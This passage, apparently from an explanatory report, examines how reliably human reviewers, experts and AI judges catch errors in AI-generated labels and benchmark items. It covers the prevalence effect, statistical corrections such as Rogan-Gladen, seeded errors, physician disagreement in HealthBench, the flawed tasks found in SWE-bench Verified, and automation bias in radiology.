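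Epping and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, which participants saw after responding. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known images were also cancerous, individual participants missed about 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the known images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

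A statistical adjustment worked better. Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues adjusted each person's answers and averaged nine of them per image, but the averages were still too low. In one example, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The researchers used the known images to work out how far to raise the averages. After this second adjustment, the crowd missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others.

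Many simpler remedies have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, such as showing people which parts of an image they have not looked at, making them wait before answering, and showing them half of the image at a time. Changing the instructions did eliminate the effect when people had to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. But the effect returned when they then had to decide whether that item was a target. A reviewer could similarly pick the most doubtful of every ten AI labels, but someone would still have to decide whether it was wrong.

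These experiments all used images. Studies with AI-written material show that people miss many errors, but not whether they miss more when errors are rare. For *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored videos on ten aspects of quality and then reviewed an AI judge's scores. The researchers had changed more than a quarter of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Although errors were this common, the reviewers objected to only 44% of the 26 planted errors that survived the researchers' screening. They also objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

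If the prevalence effect applies to AI labels, audits will exaggerate how fast a model improves. Suppose the true error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the reviewers' sensitivity falls from 70% to 50% because errors have become rarer. If there are no false alarms, the reported error rate falls from 7% to 1%, a sevenfold drop, although the true rate fell only fivefold.

### What it costs to keep reviewers alert

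Rare errors also make careful checking less worthwhile for the reviewer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes their argument that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI system rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable.

The rarer the errors, the larger the bonus a reviewer needs to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking a label at 10 cents, and the employer pays a bonus whenever the final label is right. A reviewer who approves everything still earns the bonus on every label the AI got right. Checking earns extra money only when the AI is wrong, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus multiplied by the error rate is at least 10 cents. The bonus must therefore be at least $1 per label if 10% of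 labels are wrong, $5 if 2% are wrong, and $100 if 0.1% are wrong.

An employer might therefore accept some errors, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Wharton's summary recommends using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to concentrate. Paying for each error found would also be cheaper than paying for each correct label. At an error rate of 2%, a reward of $5 per error would cost 10 cents per label on average. But the employer would need to know which reported errors were real, and the review was supposed to provide that information.

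The argument is theoretical and assumes people respond to pay, but some reviewers check carefully out of professional pride. Higher pay may not improve checking, since the small bonus in the emissions experiment made no meaningful difference.

A conscientious reviewer might also check less as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person who weighs the time spent checking against the harm from missed errors. In its main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it causes ten hours of trouble later. The best choice is then to check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, for about four minutes if 2% do, and not at all if fewer than 0.85% do. Between the first two cases, the reviewer's sensitivity falls from about 92% to 58%, even though the reviewer is just as attentive. In both cases, 0.85%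 of all drafts go out with an error, so the better AI saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through.

Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written business briefs. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The test involved one AI model and no human reviewers, but it suggests a risk in telling reviewers that a batch is "98% accurate" before they start.

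### Two audits of the same batch

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 AI labels in a batch are wrong, and two reviewers each check the whole batch. Reviewer A judges the items without seeing the labels, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly disputes 5% of the correct labels. Reviewer B sees the labels, catches 50% of the errors and never disputes a correct label, like the dependent verifiers in the statistical offices.

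| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Right labels flagged | 49 of 980 | 0 of 980 |
| Reported error rate | 6.1% | 1.0% |

The true rate is 2%, so reviewer A's estimate is three times too high and reviewer B's is half what it should be. About four in five of reviewer A's flags are false alarms, even though A correctly passes 95% of the good labels. Good labels outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the good ones produces more flags than a high catch rate on the bad ones.

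Automated checkers have the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well AI models detect made-up citations in scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the false citations and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the genuine ones. More than half of the citations in the test data were false, and about 87% of the model's flags were correct. If only 2% of citations were false and both rates stayed the same, about 10% of its flags would be correct, so a person would have to check roughly ten flagged citations to find one false one. That many false alarms would encourage the person to dismiss flags without checking them properly.

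### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a team knows a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the share of labels that are wrong from the share the reviewer flags. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The method is named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation for AI judges.

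Let p be the true share of wrong labels and q the share that the reviewer flags. Flags come either from wrong labels that the reviewer catches or from right labels that the reviewer disputes:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

q = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The reviewer would flag a share of 1 − specificity even if every label were right. Subtracting it and dividing by the expression in the last brackets gives the correction:

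p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For reviewer A, the corrected rate is (0.061 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.011 / 0.55, or 2%. For reviewer B, it is 0.01 / 0.5, also 2%, so the correction gives the true rate for both reviewers even though their reports were very different.

In practice, q varies from sample to sample, and dividing by 0.55 magnifies the variation. With a random sample of 1,000 labels, the standard error of reviewer A's flagged share is √(0.061 × 0.939 / 1,000), or 0.76 percentage points. Dividing by 0.55 raises it to 1.38 points, so the 95% interval is 2% plus or minus 2.7 points. Since a rate can't be negative, the interval runs from zero to 4.7%. The team can't tell from this audit whether the batch is almost perfect or has more than twice the expected errors, even though it knows both of the reviewer's rates exactly. With the same sample,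 a reviewer who made no mistakes would give an interval from 1.1% to 2.9%. Reviewer A would need to check almost ten times as many labels to give an interval that narrow.

The correction can also give impossible answers. If reviewer A happened to flag only 40 labels out of 1,000, fewer than the 50 false alarms expected from a perfect batch, the formula would estimate an error rate of −1.8%. Teams normally report such a result as zero, but a reported zero doesn't mean the batch is free of errors.

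Teams seldom know a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity exactly, and when errors are rare, the specificity matters more. If reviewer A's specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the same 61 flags would imply an error rate of 0.2%. If it were 96%, they would imply 3.8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that adds this uncertainty to the sampling error. Suppose the team had estimated reviewer A's specificity from 500 labels known to be right and the sensitivity from 100 known to be wrong. The formula would then raise the upper end of the interval from 4.7% to about 6.4%, with nearly all of the increase coming from the specificity. Auditing more labels would not remove this increase, because it comes from the test of the reviewer.

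Rechecking the flagged labels is often a better use of time. If someone carefully rechecked reviewer A's 61 flags and confirmed the 12 real errors, false alarms would no longer affect the estimate. Dividing the confirmed rate of 1.2% by the sensitivity of 60% again gives 2%, but the interval now runs from about 0.9% to 3.1%, less than half its previous width. This assumes that the second check makes no mistakes and that the team already knows the sensitivity, which can't be estimated from rechecking flags because the missed errors weren't flagged.

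Reviewer B's sensitivity is unknown. If B misses between 30% and 70% of errors, the range the statistical offices found, a reported rate of 1% could correspond to a true rate of 1.4% to 3.3%, before allowing for sampling error.

### Passing or failing a batch

Often a team only needs to decide whether to accept a batch, which doesn't require a precise error rate. Factories and statistical offices use acceptance sampling for this. An inspector checks a random sample and accepts the whole batch if the number of errors is no higher than a set limit. The US National Center for Health Statistics checked batches of coded medical records this way and recoded any batch that failed.

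One of its plans checked 90 records and allowed up to seven errors. If 14% of the codes in a batch were wrong, a perfect check would find about 13 errors on average, and Harris calculates that the batch would pass only 5% of the time. A verifier who missed half of the errors would find about six on average, within the limit, and the same batch would pass 71% of the time. When few codes are wrong, the two checks give almost the same result, so a manager who saw only good batches would not notice the difference.

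This plan replaced a larger one, with 900 records and up to 45 errors, as part of the savings described earlier. Harris gives the chance that a batch passes under each plan if the check is perfect:

| Codes that are wrong | 90 records, up to 7 errors | 900 records, up to 45 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 97% | 94% |
| 6% | 83% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% | almost 0% |

Both plans accept good work, but the smaller one often accepts bad work too. Harris considered this tolerable because the coders had been reliable for years and an occasional bad batch would do little harm. He warned that the small sample would be slow to reveal a lasting decline. A software update could cause such a decline in an AI judge, which would affect every later batch.

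A larger sample doesn't make up for a verifier who misses errors. Under the plan with 900 records, a batch with 10% errors should almost never pass. If the verifier misses half of those errors, the batch appears to have 5% errors, exactly at the limit, and passes slightly more than half the time.

Standards for AI labels may be much stricter than 7 errors in 90. Under the simplest strict rule, a team accepts a batch only if the sample contains no errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given limit, the team needs a number of error-free checks equal to about three divided by that limit. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 error-free checks to show that the rate is below 0.85%. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.

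These numbers assume perfect reviewers. Reviewer B misses half of the errors, so 352 clean checks would show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. Reviewer A disputes 5% of good labels, so even a perfect batch would have less than a 1% chance of passing 90 checks without a flag. The rule would be useless with reviewer A unless someone checked the flags again.

### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

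Every correction so far depends on knowing what share of errors the reviewer misses. A team can measure this by placing known mistakes among the ordinary items. If a reviewer flags 30 out of 50 seeded errors, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. The team can measure specificity in the same way, using labels known to be right. Harris cites a 1959 paper on using such "controlled errors" to estimate the true quality of a process.

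Airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted threats. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training.

Seeding errors also makes errors more common, which may help people find the real ones. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for a T or an O among similar shapes, with each target in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 extra displays that all contained a target, and pointing the target out afterwards, raised the share of real targets that people found. But when the extra displays contained only one of the letters, people got better at finding only that letter. In a later version with eye tracking, where one letter made up 80%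 of the extra targets, the overall share found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and people looked first at shapes that resembled the more common letter. Reviewers who often see seeded arithmetic mistakes might likewise get better at spotting bad arithmetic but not invented quotations.

The extra displays didn't increase false alarms, perhaps because the letters were easy to tell apart once people looked at them. Frequent targets did increase false alarms in the cell-labelling experiment and in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A team that adds seeded errors should therefore measure specificity under the same conditions, especially since a change of one percentage point can matter a lot.

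Changing how common errors are can also distort the measurement. Suppose, using Wolfe's figures, that a team's reviewers miss 7% of the errors in a test set where half of the items are wrong. They then audit a batch in which 1% of the labels are wrong, miss 30% of the errors and report an error rate of 0.7%. If the team corrects this using the 93% sensitivity from the test, it estimates an error rate of 0.75% instead of 1%. Seeding a few errors into ordinary work would give a more realistic measurement, but collecting enough of them takes longer.

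The most serious problem is that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In *EduPanel*, reviewers caught 55% of the planted scores that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. A team that planted only four-point errors would have overestimated its reviewers' catch rate for two-point errors by almost a factor of two. The researchers had also removed planted errors that reviewers couldn't verify from the video or on which expert opinion was unclear. This made the test fair, but real errors can include both kinds.

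If seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones, an audit that relies on them will underestimate the error rate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the seeded errors but only 50% of the real ones, and they report an error rate of 1% with no false alarms. Dividing by the 90% catch rate gives a corrected rate of 1.1%, but the true rate is 2%. The team may still trust the corrected rate more than the uncorrected one because it has tested its reviewers.

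People who plant errors usually change existing content, but real mistakes may be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from the papers. The systems would have looked better if he had planted no omissions. Litvak doesn't know how well his mix of errors matches the mistakes in real papers, so we can't tell from the 71% how many real mistakes the best system would find.

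Seeded errors can also be harder to catch than real ones. Many of the false citations in *HALLMARK* were genuine citations that had been altered, usually in one detail, while false citations found in published papers typically had several errors. A checker has more chances to notice a citation with a wrong title, a wrong year and invented authors than one with only a wrong year.

The best errors to seed are real mistakes that an earlier expert review found, mixed in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Even these leave out the mistakes the experts missed, so they can still make the reviewers look better than they are.

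### Correcting an AI judge's scores

The same formula applies when the imperfect reviewer is an AI judge. Suppose a team uses a judge to estimate how often a model's answers are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a smaller set of answers, called the calibration set, that the judge has also scored. The team uses these labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct the judge's score on the full set. The corrected score comes with an interval that reflects the limited size of both sets.

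The correction works badly if the judge can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures this with Youden's J, the formula's denominator, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B, where dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven.

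Human labels are expensive, so a team may measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them for both models. This can distort the comparison if the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose models A and B are each right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of their right answers. It also accepts 50% of A's wrong answers but only 30% of B's, perhaps because A writes more persuasively. The judge then accepts 82% of A's answers and 78% of B's, a false gap of four points. If the team corrects both scores with the rates measured on A, it gets the right accuracy for A, 80%, but only 70% for B, which widens the false gap to ten points. In Fiedler's biology test, using one calibration for both models ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

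Fiedler gets steadier results from PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the accuracy measured by human labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose people find that 80% of the answers in the calibration set are right. If the judge accepts 85% of those answers and 88% of a much larger set, the answers in the larger set are probably slightly better. PPI++ adds a fraction of that three-point difference to the 80%, and the fraction depends on how closely the judge follows the human labels. If the judge is useless, the fraction is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The method needs human labels for each model's answers, so it takes more labeling than a calibration shared across models.

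An AI judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate each judge with the number needed to estimate accuracy directly from a random sample. Even assuming the judge's decisions were free and unlimited, the judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as estimating accuracy directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

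All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Choi and colleagues show how the correction changes when those labels contain errors. The problem is severe when the errors being checked for are rare. In the earlier batch with 20 wrong labels in 1,000, an AI judge might catch 90% of the errors and flag only 2% of the good labels. Suppose a team tests this judge against reviewer A, whose 61 flags include 12 real errors and 49 false alarms. The judge flags about 11 of the 12 and one of the 49. It therefore appears to catch about 12 of 61 errors, or a fifth, although it catches 90%, and the team might replace it because of the reviewer's false alarms.

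If the team knows the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, it can calculate the judge's true rates. This works only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's among items with the same correct answer. That is unlikely if the reviewer has seen the judge's verdict, or if a confident tone misleads both.

A team that doesn't know how reliable its reviewers are generally can't work out the true accuracy from a single human label per item, however many items people label. If 6.1% of items are flagged, the batch could have 6% errors and careful reviewers, or 2% errors and reviewer A. To tell such cases apart, Choi and colleagues suggest collecting repeated labels or having experts decide disputed items, and including the cost in the price of a human label.

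## Are expert reviewers more reliable?

Asking experts to settle disputed labels helps only if they are right more often than the reviewers they overrule. They should be for some errors. The crowd workers who checked emissions tables missed most of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, and an accountant would presumably have caught more of them. It is less clear that expertise prevents errors caused by fatigue, screen position or seeing an existing label. Experts who know the same facts may also disagree about how serious a mistake must be before an answer fails.

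### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

The cleanest test is to have experts and non-experts judge the same answers, as in MultiPref, a public preference dataset from 2024. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of AI answers with four judgments each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowd workers. It also records how long each judgment took.

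*Diverging Preferences* (2024) treats the four annotators as a single panel and reports that they diverged on about 39% of the pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.268. For HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, the figures are 24% and 0.389. Having experts supply half of the labels didn't guarantee high agreement, but the datasets differ in their prompts, answers and rating forms, so comparing them can't show whether the experts helped.

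*RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators was, and found that most were reliable but a minority gave labels that deserved little weight. Such methods infer reliability from the labels themselves, so an expert who was right when most people were wrong could be rated unreliable.

Comparing agreement among experts, among crowd workers, and between the two groups would give better evidence of the effect of expertise. If experts agreed with each other much more often than with crowd workers, their training would be making their choices more alike. If the rates were all the same, expertise would be making little difference to which answer people chose. Neither result would measure accuracy, because a preference dataset has no gold labels to check the choices against.

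Expert review is expensive. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test in which professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, each review took an average of 109 minutes. That cost $86 at the median wages for the occupations involved, though experienced people probably charge more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid its expert annotators $250 an hour, which would bring the cost of the same review to about $450.

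### How often experts agree

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test AI answers to health questions against written criteria. Physicians marked whether answers met 34 widely shared criteria, such as whether an answer sends the user to emergency care when it should. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Most cases had only two physicians, and physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement. This gives a Cohen's kappa of a little under 0.4, no better than for the graduate students who relabelled HH-RLHF.

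AI judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared both with the same physician labels, using macro F1. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 and the physicians scored 0.672. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge, scores about 0.71. But the order can change with the sample. On 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* (2026) shares with HealthBench, the physicians scored 0.728 against each other and the AI judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674.

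A judge that performs well on one kind of criterion may do worse on another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 HealthBench criteria. The researchers first checked GPT-4.1 against physicians' marks, but those marks cover only the shared criteria, and 35,028 of the study's criteria were conversation-specific. This gap is a concern because in *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on conversation-specific criteria and stricter on shared ones.

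Professionals in other fields also disagree often. In *GDPval*, which covers 44 occupations, two experts who compared the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, and an AI grader built on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. These figures count half an agreement when only one side calls a tie, so a grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50%. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so experts may agree less about the stronger models of late 2026.

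Training doesn't remove disagreement between experts. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated how well people handled conflict and managed projects in recorded conversations. After several rounds of practice and discussion, agreement between the experts (kappa) was still between 0.45 and 0.64, and an AI judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two experts' scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time.

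Narrower questions produce much higher agreement. The expert annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* struggled to agree until the researchers told them to focus on major errors. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, breaks each task into explicit pass-or-fail criteria, on which human raters agreed 99.8% of the time. The table compares several of these studies, including *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), in which experts classified how AI models respond when a user disputes their answer.

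| Study and measure | People with each other | AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO*, macro F1 on HealthBench | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| *GDPval*, agreement with half credit for ties | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |
| Alnasser and colleagues, Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| *MKA*, same pass-or-fail verdict | 99.8% | 96.2% |

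In the last row, the judge disagreed with people on 3.8% of verdicts, about nineteen times as often as people disagreed with each other (0.2%). *MKA* describes the judge as reaching 96.4% of human agreement, which makes the result look better than it is. Because people agreed so closely with each other, most of the judge's disagreements with them are probably its own mistakes. But when experts agree only 70% of the time, the rate alone isn't enough to tell who is mistaken.

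### Where the physicians' disagreement comes from

Psychologists distinguish several reasons why expert judgments differ. One expert may be stricter overall than another (level noise), experts may be strict about different things (pattern noise), and the same expert may decide differently on another day (occasion noise).

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench marks, and that removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. They attribute another 81.8% of the variation to pattern and occasion noise, but that share must also include real differences in quality between answers, because their model has no separate term for the individual case. Judging by the disagreement rate, differences between physicians make up about 60% of the variation,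 and general strictness accounts for roughly one twenty-fifth of those differences.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know, compared with 13.4% when only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Supplying the missing details would probably settle some disputes, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. Physicians who graded cases in their own specialty agreed no more than others, but this is a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

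HealthBench can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2017 study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In an earlier study, agreement between pathologists on such cases was 48%. Experts may therefore agree with their own earlier opinions on borderline cases hardly more often than with a colleague's.

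### Matching experts without being right

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other by always giving the most common answer. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer a blunt answer, and two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time. A judge that always picks the blunt answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. It would score just as well if the majority were mistaken.

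Reviewers can agree often partly because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two experts and a judge label 100 items, each with two possible labels. On 80 ordinary items, each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, so any two agree on 82% of them. The other 20 items contain a convincing error that all three miss. Any two then agree on 85.6% of the whole set, so the judge agrees with each expert as often as the experts agree with each other. Someone who assumed that all errors were unrelated would conclude from this rate that each was right about 92% of the time, when each was actually right 72% of the time.

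This can easily happen with AI judges, which learned from human-written text and often from human labels. A false belief that is common among professionals may be common in both.

Raters with similar agreement rates can also make very different mistakes. Alnasser and colleagues had a judge and two experts decide whether a model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The judge agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did (kappa of 0.52 and 0.54). But the two experts gave the same label to 69 of the 100 replies that both had read, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those 69. It did much better, at 85.2%, when the question was only whether the model had kept its claim in some form, so it could recognize a reversal but drew finer distinctions differently from both experts.

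Some errors depend on whose work the judge is grading. The *GDPval* grader, which runs on an OpenAI model, agreed less with experts when it graded OpenAI's stronger models. An average across all models would make this difference harder to see. The experts were open to a similar bias, since they might have recognized a model from habits such as Claude's use of the first person.

### What developers missed in SWE-bench Verified

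A computer applies software tests the same way every time, so their pass-or-fail results are highly consistent, but they can still be wrong. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives an AI model a real problem report and the code it concerns, then runs hidden tests on the model's solution. Some of the tests rejected good solutions, so OpenAI had 93 professional developers screen 1,699 of the problems.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a careful review of coding problems. Reviewers had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then reviewed each problem separately, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. They objected to the tests in 61.1% of the problems and to unclear descriptions in 38.3%. This process removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified,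 which became a standard measure of coding ability.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. They judged that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws:

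- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that gave the function another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is already above the earlier estimate of a 5 to 10% error rate in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. More flaws may remain among the problems OpenAI didn't audit, because a model that has seen the original solution in training can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

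The screen may still have caught most of the flawed problems. It removed about 1,160 of the 1,699. If all of these were flawed, along with 16% of the 540 or so that passed, the screen caught about 93% of the flawed problems. The true share is probably lower, since OpenAI admits that the strict rule also removed good problems. Even a sensitive check left about one in six of the remaining problems unfair because so many were flawed at the start.

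Each developer's accuracy is harder to estimate. If the screen missed 7% of the flawed problems and the three developers made unrelated mistakes, each must have missed about 40% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is roughly 0.07). If they tended to overlook the same flaws, each may have missed far fewer. It seems likely that they did, because to notice that a test is too narrow, a developer has to think of a correct solution that would fail it, and the official solution always passes.

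OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before seeing the AI analysis, and together marked 249 as broken (34.1% of the benchmark). A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%).

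In the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a developer who audited the benchmark alone judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Much of the gap between this estimate and the engineers' seems to come from their different definitions. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass, which makes a task too easy but not unsolvable. Without those tasks, the engineers' figure falls to about 25%.

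### Experts shown a wrong machine answer

Most direct tests of automation bias in experts come from medical imaging, where researchers can show radiologists a scan with deliberately wrong advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggested category, which was sometimes wrong:

| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
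|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how accurate they would have been without any suggestion. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a trial in which the AI made no mistakes would have shown little of the benefit of experience.

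In another experiment, an AI's false alarms had no overall effect on the most experienced readers. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI help, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, such as an ordinary loop in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers confidently dismissed 63.3% of these false alarms when reading without the AI, but only 23.3% when reading with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, which could be chance. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times.

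Each group had only three readers. The scans mainly tested whether readers would accept a false alarm, not whether they would find an aneurysm the AI had missed. Many readers assumed the software was designed to miss very little and weren't worried about missed aneurysms. Two said they would order a follow-up examination for legal reasons even when they doubted the AI's finding, so a reviewer can act on an AI's finding without believing it.

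Other studies mostly find that experience helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading estimates nearly halved new residents' accuracy on malignant cases but had no clear effect on residents who had completed breast imaging training. But a small mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found no significant difference in errors by experience. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also cites work on chest X-rays in which even experts followed wrong advice after hearing that the system was unreliable.

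The results may be mixed because experts are best at rejecting a machine's wrong suggestion when they can check it directly. A specialist who looks at a blood vessel the machine has marked can see that it is a normal loop. Choosing between neighbouring categories of suspicion on a mammogram is less clear-cut, so a wrong suggestion can seem reasonable.

If so, experts should be easy to influence on texts that allow several interpretations, and the little evidence available is consistent with this. In Choi and colleagues' experiment on policy interviews, all four experts moved toward GPT-4's labels when they could see them. Those who used the model's suggestions while drawing up the list of topics at first questioned its broad labels, then grew more comfortable with them. The crowd workers studied by Schroeder and colleagues also shifted strongly, but the tasks and measures differed too much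 to show which group shifted more.

Experts can also be generous when they review a machine's work. In the business study, they wrote their own criteria and scores before they saw the AI judge's. They then called its grading acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time, although its scores were within ten points of theirs only 40% of the time. They may have thought a range of scores was reasonable, but an audit that recorded only their approval would have missed most of the differences.

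### One expert as the gold label

Experts make fewer errors from lack of knowledge, and they are usually less swayed by a wrong machine answer. There is less evidence that their remaining errors come mostly from consistent differences in the standards they apply. In HealthBench, differences in how strict the experts were overall explained little of their disagreement, and the pathologists often contradicted themselves. A single expert's label on a borderline item therefore reflects some chance as well as some personal judgment.

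The choice of expert changes how good an AI judge appears. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups of physicians make the same 82,500 decisions about answers to Chinese medical questions. Its AI judge scored 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' overall scores for the same case differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Agreement with the final adjudicated gold labels was 0.858 for one physician and 0.898 for the other, so either physician alone would have produced somewhat different labels.

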